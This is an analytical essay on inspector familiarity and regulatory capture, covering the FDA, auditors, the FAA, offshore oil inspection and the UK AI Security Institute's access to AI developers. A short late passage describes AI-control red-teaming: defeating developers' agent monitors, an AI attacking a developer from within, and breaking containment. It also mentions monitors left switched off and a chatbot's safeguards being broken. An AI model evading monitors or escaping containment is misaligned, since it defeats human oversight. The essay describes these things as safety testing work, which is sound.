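The best evidence on familiarity in FDA inspections comes from medical devices. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) asked whether the grade an investigator gives a plant predicts later recalls of its products, and whether the prediction gets worse when the investigator has been there before. Their data cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*.

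Each inspection receives one of three grades. "Official action" is the harshest, "voluntary action" leaves the company to correct the problems itself, and "no action" means the investigator found nothing requiring a response. About 16% of the grades were official action, 39% voluntary action and 45% no action.

To relate these grades to recalls, Ball and his co-authors used a Cox model, a standard method for studying how soon an event happens:

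recall rate = baseline rate × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the plant or the inspection, such as the number of products the plant makes, and each β measures how strongly that fact is associated with recalls. For example, a β of 0.19 corresponds to a recall rate about 21% higher (e^0.19 ≈ 1.21). The model also accounted for the company's past recalls and for lasting differences between companies.

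Grades did predict recalls. The study's online appendix implies that the recall rate after a "no action" grade was about a third lower than after the harshest grade, and after "voluntary action" about a quarter lower. But the grades became less informative as an investigator returned to the same plant. In the version of the model that used all the data, the β for "no action" was −0.31, and each further visit by the same person added 0.16 to it:

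recall rate after "no action" ÷ recall rate after "official action" = e^(−0.31 + 0.16n)

Here n is the number of visits beyond the model's starting point.

| Further visits by the same investigator | Recall rate after "no action", compared with "official action" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% lower |
| 1 | 14% lower |
| 2 | 1% higher |

So after two more visits, a clean grade predicted nothing. The speed of this decline is uncertain, because the margin of error around 0.16 runs from about 0.04 to 0.28, but most of the study's checks also found a decline.

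The recall rate also rose, whatever grade the investigator gave. It was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The 57% figure is less reliable because the data contain 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits.

### Familiarity or something else

Ball suggested that investigators become complacent, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). Siemsen said in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that managers who know their investigator may relax their standards. Both explanations could be true, and the data cannot separate them.

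If investigators had simply become more lenient as they grew familiar with a plant, they should have given the harshest grade less often. A test in the appendix showed no measurable change, but the estimate is imprecise. It is consistent with each extra visit cutting the odds of the harshest grade by 18% or raising them by 27%. Unchanged grades could also reflect growing leniency if the plant was getting worse.

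Another possibility is that the FDA sent experienced investigators back to plants it was already worried about. Ball and his co-authors found that neither a plant's previous grade nor its recent recalls predicted how familiar its next investigator would be with it. Familiar investigators did go more often to plants whose products needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval. The model accounted for product type, though perhaps not for everything that makes such plants risky. The result also held when the researchers considered only routine inspections, where the FDA has less reason to pick a particular person, and when they accounted for permanent differences between investigators.

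Ball prefers recalls to violation counts as a measure of quality, because fewer violations could mean either a better plant or an investigator who misses more, while recalls are hard to manipulate. That is reasonable, but a recall happens only after somebody notices a defect and the company acts on it. An investigator who knows a plant well might cause more recalls by finding defects that a stranger would miss, which would be good for patients. Two results count against this explanation for the rise in recalls. If it were right, familiar investigators' grades should have predicted recalls better, but they predicted them worse. The rise also appeared only when the same investigator made consecutive visits.

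That second result is the most interesting one in the appendix. In about 73% of repeat visits, nobody else had inspected the plant in between, and each of these visits was associated with a recall rate about 22% higher. When another investigator had visited in the meantime, the first investigator's return was associated with a rate about 40% lower. An investigator who comes back after a colleague's visit still knows the plant but can also compare findings with the colleague's, and the managers have had to satisfy two people. The 40% seems too large to take at face value. It rests on 423 visits and varied greatly with the grade, so some other difference between these plants may have contributed.

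In most versions of the model, an investigator's experience at other plants made no difference to recalls. In the version that allowed for permanent differences between investigators, each inspection elsewhere was associated with a recall rate about 1% lower. The problem seems to come from familiarity with one plant rather than from general experience. Ball and his co-authors recommend rotating investigators, which other fields have also tried, and planning the order in which they visit plants.

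These investigators were in the factories only for inspections, and in about a third of cases they had been there before. So the study doesn't directly test the effect of distance, and its results don't contradict the finding that nearby bank examiners were slightly tougher than distant ones. They do suggest that an evaluator can become too familiar with a company after a visit or two. An AI evaluator who tests each new model from the same developer may face much of the same risk, even from an office thousands of miles away.

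### Offices near foreign factories

Drug manufacturing has moved abroad since Vince's teams went to Upjohn, and much of the US supply now comes from India and China. The FDA opened offices in both countries in 2008 and 2009. Staff who lived there were supposed to reach plants on shorter notice and learn how local companies and regulators worked.

Most inspectors still flew in from the United States. GAO told Congress in December 2019 that staff from the China office carried out 27% of the FDA's drug inspections in China, and staff from the India office carried out only 10% of those in India. The FDA had trouble filling jobs in its foreign offices, where nearly half of the positions were vacant in mid-2016, according to an earlier GAO report.

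Visiting inspectors also gave plants as much as 12 weeks' warning, whereas inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced. A company can use that time to clean up a factory or tidy its records. In 2014 the FDA began a trial of inspections in India with little or no notice. Katherine Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections ending in the harshest grade rose by almost 60%, and that the agency ended the trial in 2015 without explanation. In May 2025, after newer trials in India and China, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad.

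The Indian trial is better evidence for unannounced inspections than for basing inspectors nearby. An inspector from Maryland who arrived without warning would presumably have seen the same faults. But a local office makes unannounced visits more practical, because inspectors who need a visa and a flight will find it harder to surprise a company. This benefit doesn't depend on knowing the company's staff, so the office could send a different inspector each time without losing it.

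Unannounced inspections have drawbacks too. SupplyChainBrain notes that inspectors sometimes arrive at a foreign plant that isn't operating and have nothing to inspect. It also describes a GAO finding that the FDA had been choosing destinations from a list of 1,000 foreign plants it had apparently never inspected, many of which turned out not to be subject to inspection. Staff stationed abroad ought to be good at checking such a list.

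### Inspectors on the slaughter line

American slaughterhouses have the closest inspection of any industry discussed here. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture examine animals before slaughter and every carcass afterwards. A plant cannot sell its meat without their mark of approval, so it has to stop if they don't turn up. An AI developer, by contrast, could keep training its model if its evaluators walked out.

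Inspectors in the plant are also supposed to do the inspecting. In 2000, a federal appeals court rejected a plan for company employees to examine the carcasses while government inspectors watched. The court held that the law required the government's inspectors to do the examining. A similar question arises about whether evaluators inside an AI company run tests or only read the results of the company's own.

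As with nuclear plants, there are no slaughterhouses without inspectors for comparison, so the evidence is a series of cases. In 1971, federal prosecutors in Boston charged about 40 meat inspectors with taking gifts from the companies they inspected. Peter Schuck (1972), in *The Curious Case of the Indicted Meat Inspectors*, argued that the rules were so numerous that an inspector who enforced all of them would have closed every plant. Inspectors therefore had to decide which violations to overlook, and they depended on the companies' cooperation for the rest. Under those conditions, inspectors could easily see a parcel of meat at the end of the week as ordinary courtesy. The companies also reimbursed the government for inspectors' overtime, so an inspector's pay depended partly on how long the plant ran.

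Regulators tend to treat small favours separately from bribes. A version of the FDA's inspection manual archived in 2009 has one section on gifts, luncheons and snacks and another on attempted bribery.

Even a full-time inspector with legal powers can miss what happens nearby. In 2008, an animal welfare group released secretly filmed video of workers using force to make sick cows stand at a slaughterhouse in Chino, California. Government inspectors worked at the plant, but they looked at the animals at predictable times that the workers knew. Some cows had collapsed after passing inspection, and the company had not called the government veterinarian back to examine them, though the rules required it. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, then the largest meat recall in American history.

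## What rotating inspectors does to leniency and skill

Agencies that worry about familiarity usually rotate their inspectors, which may reduce leniency but also wastes much of what an inspector knew about the old site. We cannot tell which effect is larger from the nuclear regulator's seven-year limit or the FDA's repeat visits to device factories, because nobody assigned some inspectors to rotate and others to stay. Researchers have done something close to that in laboratory experiments.

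### A bribery game with changing partners

In June 1998 the German government told its departments to rotate staff in posts vulnerable to corruption. Rotation is expensive, and there was no clear evidence that it reduced bribery. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested whether it did, using students at the University of Bonn. The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), reached the same conclusion.

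Half the students played firms and half played officials, though their instructions never mentioned bribery. Each round had three steps:

1. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency, or offer nothing. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers.
2. If the official accepted, the firm paid the bribe and the official received three times the amount. There was then a 0.3% chance that the computer would disqualify both players and wipe out their earnings.
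3. The official chose between an honest decision and one that favoured the firm. A favour cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 talers.

| Talers earned in the round | Firm | Official | Each of the 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| No bribe, favour | 56 | 30 | −3 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, favour | 48 | 48 | −3 |

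If the two players meet only once, an official who cares only about money will take the 6-taler bribe and then decide honestly, which pays 54 talers instead of 48. A firm that expects this will offer nothing. When the same two people play repeatedly, a favour still costs the official 6 talers, but another bribe of 6 would bring in 18, so the favour pays if it raises the chance of another such bribe by more than about a third.

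In an earlier experiment by Abbink and two colleagues, 18 pairs stayed together for 30 rounds. In the new one, 54 students played the same game, but the computer drew new pairs every round. The average offer was 44% lower, at 1.65 talers instead of 2.93. Officials favoured the firm in 14.3% of rounds, compared with 43.3% in the fixed pairs. They turned bribes down about as often as officials in fixed pairs, but did less in return for the bribes they accepted.

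One weakness is that the two groups played at different times, although they used the same software and their instructions differed only on how players were paired. The rotation was also less thorough than the students thought. The computer drew partners from groups of three firms and three officials, so a firm met the same official in about one round out of three without knowing it. Bribery presumably fell because the students believed they would not have the same partner in the next round.

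The students were anonymous and never spoke to each other, so they could not develop friendships or a shared outlook. The game tests whether rotation weakens capture through interest when officials expect future payments from the same firm. An inspector's liking for a plant's managers doesn't depend on such payments, and the experiment did not measure how quickly those feelings fade after a move or form again at the next plant.

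The officials also needed no skill, because they always knew which decision was the honest one, whereas a real inspector has to find the fault first. In terms of the earlier equation, the game measures something like the chance of reporting a fault and leaves out the chance of seeing it. Rotation could therefore do harm in the game only by chance. Abbink acknowledges that the experiment leaves out the drawbacks of rotation, including extra training and the loss of officials who know their current work well.

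Real rotation is also much slower. The students changed partners after every decision, but an inspector posted to a plant for seven years deals with the same managers hundreds of times. For most of that time the inspector is in the same position as students in the fixed pairs, so the experiment suggests rotation would have little benefit until the posting is nearly over.

In later experiments, rotation changed how officials behaved, but its effect on firms' bribe offers varied. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning a favour for a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, rotation made officials in both countries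 more likely to take a bribe and give nothing in return. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, while Chinese firms responded differently.

Some customs services move officers between offices at regular intervals, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. Rotation may suit customs better than nuclear power, because an officer can probably learn to check shipments at a new port faster than a resident inspector can learn a new reactor, and because bribery is a bigger part of the problem in customs.

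### Auditors who go back to the same factory

The evidence from real inspections concerns private auditors who check working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Their mistakes can be serious. In 2012, auditors certified the working conditions at a factory in Pakistan only weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the records of one of the world's largest auditing firms to analyse 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid minimum wages and blocked fire exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. The study compares audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. It also adjusts for the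 number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix problems over time. A factory's fourth audit found about 2.8 fewer violations than its first, whoever carried it out.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Best-trained member had taken one more in-house course | 2% more |
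| All-female team, compared with all-male | 5–6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |

A returning auditor lowers the count from about 6.5 violations to 6.2. The result is statistically significant, but the margin of error implied by the published figures allows for a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about 7%. The true effect of familiarity could be larger than the estimate because the researchers counted a team as returning even if only one member had been there before. They also could not see visits before 2004, so some auditors they treated as new to a factory may have known it well.

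Short and colleagues suggest that a returning auditor may look again at the problems found last time and miss new ones, or may have become friendly with the managers. They could not distinguish between these explanations, which matters because a checklist or a second auditor might help someone who has stopped noticing violations but would do less about someone who notices them and keeps quiet. A returning auditor may also know which apparent violations have an innocent explanation. Unlike the study of FDA inspections, which used product recalls, the researchers had no separate measure of factory conditions, so they could not check whether the missing violations were real.

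The auditing firm said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team. This makes it less likely that the firm was sending familiar auditors to factories that had improved. Managers at several auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same auditor back could make an audit quicker and cheaper, which gave the firms a reason to avoid rotation.

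Experience affected the count more than familiarity did. With t as the years that the team's longest-serving member had worked for the auditing firm, the estimates imply:

violations reported ∝ e^(0.07t − 0.004t²)

A team whose longest-serving member had served five years would report about 13% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had served two. The gain shrinks each year and stops after roughly nine years. Auditors with postgraduate degrees did not report significantly more violations, but courses on practical skills, such as spotting a falsified payroll, did help.

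So rotation can be worthwhile if the auditors stay in the profession. Someone who moves from one factory to another keeps the skills gained over five years of auditing and loses only the knowledge of one site. But if rotation makes auditors with five years' experience resign, and people with two years' experience replace them, each replacement would find about 12% fewer violations, while every audit by a fresh team would find about 4% more. The gain would disappear if about a third of the auditors left. This is a rough calculation from rounded estimates, and it counts a violation about toilets the same as a locked fire exit, but it does show that the nuclear regulator had reason to worry about resignations.

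Who paid the auditor had twice as large an effect as whether the auditor was familiar, so a brand that rotates auditors but lets factories pay them leaves the larger problem in place. The brand could change who pays, and also send teams of women and men, without losing auditors' knowledge of a factory. Short and colleagues suggest that women and men may notice different things and that factory workers, who are often women, may talk more openly to a woman.

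Workplace audits are ultimately meant to improve conditions, not to record as many violations as possible. In a separate study of thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially if the auditors were highly trained. A good relationship with managers may therefore help get a fault fixed even if it makes the auditor slightly less likely to record it. An AI evaluator whose main job is to inform the public can't rely on this, because the public learns nothing from a fault that the developer fixes quietly.

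### Financial auditors and old school ties

Accounting firms have long had to rotate their auditors. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the partner who leads the audit of a company listed in the United States must hand over to a colleague after five years. The firm itself can stay, along with its files and most of its staff.

Researchers disagree about whether rotating audit partners helps. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used data from the American audit regulator. On average, it found no decline in audit quality the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found a benefit in China, where auditors made companies correct their draft accounts more often in the outgoing partner's last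 year and in the incoming partner's first.

The improvement in the outgoing partner's last year came even though the partner was as familiar with the client as ever. A likely reason is that the partner expected a successor to look through the work. Part of the benefit of rotation may therefore come from expecting a second opinion, which an organisation could provide without moving anyone permanently. The results for device factories also support this explanation, because a colleague's intervening visit seemed to remove the harm from familiarity.

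The two studies used different measures in different countries, so they do not directly contradict each other. American accounting firms also plan handovers carefully to avoid disruption, which may reduce both the harm and the benefit of rotation. If a new partner relies on the same team and the previous year's files, much of the old outlook will remain.

Rotation is less useful against ties that predate the audit. Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, compared Chinese auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives with auditors who had not. The connected auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, particularly when the client was in financial trouble. Their clients were also more likely to later revise their reported profits downwards, which suggests that the favourable opinions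 were often wrong. Rotation would eventually replace a connected auditor, but the tie exists from the first day, and the next auditor may have attended the same university.

### Southwest Airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has an inspection office for each of the big American airlines. After a Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight in 1988, the FAA ordered airlines to check older 737s regularly for fuselage cracks. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) describes how Southwest Airlines came to fly 46 aircraft that had missed these checks.

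Southwest discovered the problem on 14 March 2007 and told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline the next day. FAA rules required the airline to ground the aircraft and the inspector to make sure it did. The inspector instead encouraged Southwest to report the violation through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it any penalty, and knowingly let the aircraft keep flying. The aircraft made another 1,451 flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When Southwest checked them, it found cracks in five.

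The airline's regulatory compliance manager was a former FAA inspector who had reported to this same principal inspector. He had moved from the FAA to Southwest in two weeks. He represented the airline to the FAA and managed its compliance with safety orders and its voluntary disclosures. The principal inspector was therefore handling disclosures from a former subordinate, and could accept and close them without a manager's review.

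The inspector general concluded that the office had developed "an overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest, and recommended that the FAA periodically rotate its supervisory inspectors. The FAA refused. It said that regularly relocating inspectors and their families was impractical, and that the yearly cost would be exorbitant. It had priced a scheme in which everyone moved every three years:

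| Who would rotate | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Principal inspectors | $12 million |
| Principal inspectors and managers | $27 million |
| All flight inspectors | $129.3 million |

The recommendation covered only supervisory inspectors, so the largest figure does not apply. It is hard to judge whether $12 million or $27 million a year would have been good value, because the inspector general had no estimate of how much leniency rotation would prevent. The review also omits how long the principal inspector had been overseeing Southwest, so it is unclear whether a three-year limit would have moved that person in time.

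Rotating everyone could have backfired, because the two whistleblowers who exposed the affair were FAA inspectors too. One had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance with safety orders as early as 2003 and began pressing for a wider review in 2006. A three-year limit might well have moved him to another airline before then. The FAA had last reviewed Southwest's system for complying with such orders in 1999, and at the time of the disclosure its inspectors had left 21 key inspections undone for at least five years. Without the records those checks would have produced, a newcomer would have had trouble seeing a pattern.

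After the FAA's refusal, the inspector general suggested that the agency could instead identify inspectors who had grown too close to an airline and reassign them. This would cost less than moving everyone, but it relies on managers to recognise which inspectors are too close, and the managers responsible for Southwest had done that badly. They took one of the whistleblowers off oversight work for five months after an anonymous complaint, which the principal inspector reportedly attributed to someone at the airline. Nobody substantiated the complaint. They only transferred the principal inspector to another FAA office. At Northwest Airlines, too, managers gave an experienced inspector desk duties after the airline complained about him. A fixed rotation schedule is crude, but an airline cannot use it to remove an inspector it dislikes.

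The FAA accepted two other recommendations that addressed the problem more directly. One was to have a manager sign off on each voluntary disclosure, which would have put a second person between the principal inspector and the former colleague. The other was to write a rule that would bar former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they had inspected. Under that rule, Southwest could still have hired the former colleague for other work.

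Neither change would help if the closeness was between senior officials and the company. The Transportation Department later upheld allegations that senior FAA leaders had interfered with the oversight of Southwest, according to AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines*. Senior officials had apologised to the airline for "heavy-handed" inspectors, and a former acting head of the FAA had a "cozy" relationship with the airline's chief executive, which rotating inspectors would not have affected.

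### Lake Charles and the people who grew up together

Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service inspected offshore oil and gas platforms for the US government. One of its district offices was in Lake Charles, Louisiana. In 2008, an anonymous letter accused the service's staff of taking gifts from the companies they inspected. The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) confirmed much of what the letter alleged.

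Companies had paid for inspectors' meals and for their places in shooting, fishing and golf events. One inspector admitted taking part in 12 such events. Two inspectors flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane, invited by a friend who managed offshore work for a production company. Federal rules barred gifts worth more than $20 at a time or $50 a year from such sources. All staff in the Gulf of Mexico region had annual ethics training, yet only one person declared any gifts or paid travel between 2005 and 2009.

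Larry Williamson, the district manager, said almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms they now inspected. They had grown up in the same towns as the industry's staff, and some had been friends with them since childhood. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," he said. The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, was most concerned about how easily people moved between the industry and the government, though she accepted that the service needed to hire people with industry experience.

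The small hiring pool explains why the inspectors and the oil workers knew each other, and it is also a reason why rotation between nearby offices might achieve little. Island Operating Company, the contractor named in the letter, won a safety award in the Lake Charles district in 2004 and another in the Lafayette district in 2006. An inspector who moved between the two offices could have met the same company again. AI evaluators who rotate among a handful of developers may have a similar problem.

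But the hiring pool does not explain the gifts very well. In January 2007, the service dismissed Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans, for accepting trips and other gifts worth about $6,678 from a drilling contractor. Staff at Lake Charles then largely stopped accepting gifts, according to the interviews, though they had the same hometowns and friends as before. One inspector recalled managers telling staff to pay their own way at shooting events. Before that, senior managers had attended the events, and several inspectors said they had thought the practice was acceptable.

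People under investigation have a reason to say they stopped, so this evidence is weaker than a record of gifts would be. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010) reports that the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, asked the inspector general to investigate whether violations had continued after the new ethics rules of 2009. Even so, a sudden change after one dismissal suggests that managers had more control over the gifts than Williamson's account of lifelong friendships implies.

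It is less clear whether the friendships affected inspections. In a 2006 email, an inspector told an oil company employee that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He later denied ever neglecting his duties in exchange for a gift. If the email was accurate, the gifts didn't make him more lenient, because he was already lenient towards his friends. Banning gifts would then have made the office look better without changing what he reported. Another inspector said that the companies got a "better working relationship" and that he had never overlooked a violation out of friendship.

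The inspector general also looked at an inspector who negotiated a job with Island Operating Company, his former employer, while still inspecting its platforms. Between October 2007 and May 2008, he inspected them 47 times and recorded 16 violations. After the job talks began in June 2008, he inspected them four more times and recorded no violations.

That looks suspicious, but four inspections are very few. If each of the 16 violations came from a different inspection, 31 of the 47 had found nothing, and the chance of four clean inspections in a row would be:

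(31 ÷ 47)⁴ ≈ 19%

If several violations came from the same inspection, the chance would be even higher. The inspections were improper regardless of the results, because the rules required him to get a written waiver before working on matters that affected a prospective employer. Federal prosecutors declined to bring a case over the investigation's findings.

Short and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, which found that inspectors of offshore oil platforms imposed milder penalties on operators they had dealt with before. Larger teams of inspectors were stricter, which is another argument for adding a second person.

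In May 2010, weeks after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf, Kendall said the service planned controls such as a two-year waiting period to limit conflicts of interest. That December, the inspector general's report *A New Horizon* (2010) recommended that the service's successor evaluate the advantages of rotating inspectors among districts and regions. The recommendation was part of a discussion of poor communication and inconsistent practice, not friendship. Some inspectors had said they wanted to work in other districts to see how things were done there. Inspectors had no formal training and certification programme, and some districts had many deepwater rigs while at least one had none, so they could have learned a lot from a posting elsewhere.

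Inspectors in the Gulf had close ties to people in the industry but little contact with its equipment. Fifty-five inspectors covered more than 3,000 production facilities, and fewer than 3% of their inspections in the 2009 fiscal year were unannounced, compared with 92% in the Pacific region, where five inspectors covered 23 facilities. Some operators in the Gulf stopped work when an inspector arrived and waited for the inspector to leave. An inspector from another district would have had the same trouble seeing that work, unless the agency also required operators to give notice of critical operations so that an inspector could watch.

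## Government AI institutes and the San Francisco office

Government AI institutes mostly have to ask developers for access, whereas bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter the places they oversee. One of the largest institutes is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill.

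In May 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered. The office could show whether being in the same city as developers helps an evaluator gain more goodwill or hire better staff.

### The plan for an office

The office was to open that summer with a technical team under a research director, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said it would let Britain hire from the Bay Area and engage with the world's largest AI labs. A third aim was to work more closely with the US AI Safety Institute, according to AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. San Francisco was an odd location for this third aim, since the US institute was part of the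 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose main campus is in Maryland.

The office would have had the practical benefit of letting testers work the same hours as the developer's staff. London is usually eight hours ahead of San Francisco, so the developer's staff arrive at nine just as a tester in London leaves at five. A question sent from London in the morning often isn't answered until the next day, while a colleague in San Francisco could ask it over lunch.

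It is unclear whether the office opened on time, or at all. Britain changed government in July 2024, just when it was due to open. AISI's *Careers* page now offers staff a desk in London or one of six other British cities, and mentions none abroad. The jobs listed on *Current openings at AI Security Institute* are also in London. The San Francisco office may have closed, or it may still exist as a small office that isn't hiring. Without an opening date or a headcount, nobody can credit it with much influence, but the order of events still helps to rule out some effects.

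### When the institute got access

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The British government says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will give it early or priority access to models |
| November 2023 | At a summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers back government testing of new models before release, and Britain launches the institute |
| February 2024 | The institute reports that it has begun testing models before release |
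| April 2024 | Politico reports that most of the big developers have not given it such access |
| May 2024 | The institute publishes its first test results, on models already available to the public, and announces the San Francisco office |
| June 2024 | Anthropic says the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release |
| August 2024 | The US institute signs agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
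| November and December 2024 | The two institutes publish joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
| April 2026 | The British institute tests Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic has not released to the public |
| September 2026 | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies have tested them |
| October 2026 | The White House reverses the request |

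In early 2024, AISI wrote in its third progress report that pre-release testing was under way, but two months later Politico's sources said that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. These accounts could both be right if the early tests were of Google DeepMind's models.

The first developer to cooperate may well have been Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, the same city as the institute. That is the best evidence here that distance matters. But Google DeepMind also began as a British company and probably had more to lose by annoying British ministers, which may also explain its cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic also had London offices by then, although their most senior staff were mostly in California.

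The San Francisco office cannot explain the institute's access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Anthropic released the model on 20 June 2024, a month after Donelan announced the office, and the institute had already finished its tests. Even on the original schedule, the office would barely have had time to open. The American agreements came two months after the release, so they can't explain that access either. They probably did matter for the joint tests in the autumn, since they promised the US institute access to major new models before and after release.

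### How Washington closed and reopened the door

Access in 2026 depended heavily on the US government. In April, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

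Five months later, Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both developers to wait. An official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

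The interruption lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report. Even in that short a time, a developer can release a model, which ends the chance to test it before release.

The obvious change between April and September was in what the US government wanted. The institute was no farther from San Francisco, and its staff were no worse at testing. An office in San Francisco would have done little to help, because it would still have belonged to a foreign government. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in 2026 the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which would presumably have included a British tester living in California. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

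### Why developers cooperated

Political pressure may have helped the institute gain access as well as lose it. The developers made their promises publicly to a prime minister, and Anthropic's first reported pre-release test with the institute came two months after Politico embarrassed the companies that were holding back. But Anthropic may have been preparing for such a test anyway.

The institute's technical reputation may also explain why developers lend it their models. In return, they get skilled attackers looking for weaknesses. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and its leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds. The institute's government links add to its appeal, since few private testers can draw on staff from British intelligence agencies.

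Reputation and access are hard to separate, though, because an institute that receives many unreleased models gets better at testing them, which gives developers more reason to send the next one. Between 2024 and 2026 the institute also gained staff and money while the models became more dangerous, so any of these could explain its better access. A record of how long developers took to answer the institute's questions, before and after it had anyone in San Francisco, would be better evidence about the effect of proximity than the dates of the tests.

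Other countries' experience doesn't show whether being near developers helps an institute get access to their models. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, and none of them received Mythos in April. Britain's did, although it apparently wasn't advertising a San Francisco office by then, so distance may not explain the difference even if the other institutes had no staff near the developers. The British institute is also older than most of the others and has more money, and Australia's opened only in 2026. One model is also a very small sample.

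### What the institute can see from London

AISI already has some of the access that people hope to gain by moving closer to developers, which goes well beyond sending questions to a finished model. AISI's *Control Red Team*, a job advertisement from September 2026, describes a London team that tries to defeat the monitors developers use to catch misbehaving AI agents, including monitors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Recruits would work out how an AI might attack a developer from within and try to break the isolated environments meant to contain it.

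A team in London can find that a monitor misses certain attacks, but it needs the developer's staff to tell it where the monitor is switched on. Part of the problem in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was that monitors were not running.

AISI says on its *About* page that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers are not told how the top models are trained and created. Perhaps developers explain their safeguards but not their training methods. If so, the institute would struggle to investigate dangerous behaviour that appears during training and later becomes hidden.

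The New York Times also reports that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. That may be sensible when a finding would help someone build a weapon, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the institute ever softens a finding to please a developer.

### Staff numbers and pay

Hiring was the other main reason for going to San Francisco. The institute's progress reports and website show roughly how fast it grew.

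| Date | Technical staff |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 AI researcher in the whole department |
| February 2024 | 23 |
| May 2024 | More than 30 |
| End of 2024 (target set in February) | 50–60 |
| 2026 | More than 100 |

The first figure comes from AISI's May 2024 report, in which the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled his arrival. The last figure is the institute's count of its technical staff. The New York Times put the entire workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, so the institute and the newspaper either count staff differently or give figures from different months.

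The institute added 22 researchers in the roughly eight months up to February 2024, or nearly three a month. From May 2024 it added at least 70 more over about two years, again about three a month. Its growth shows no sign of a jump after the San Francisco announcement. These are net figures, so they don't show how many people left, and the institute might have grown more slowly without the plan.

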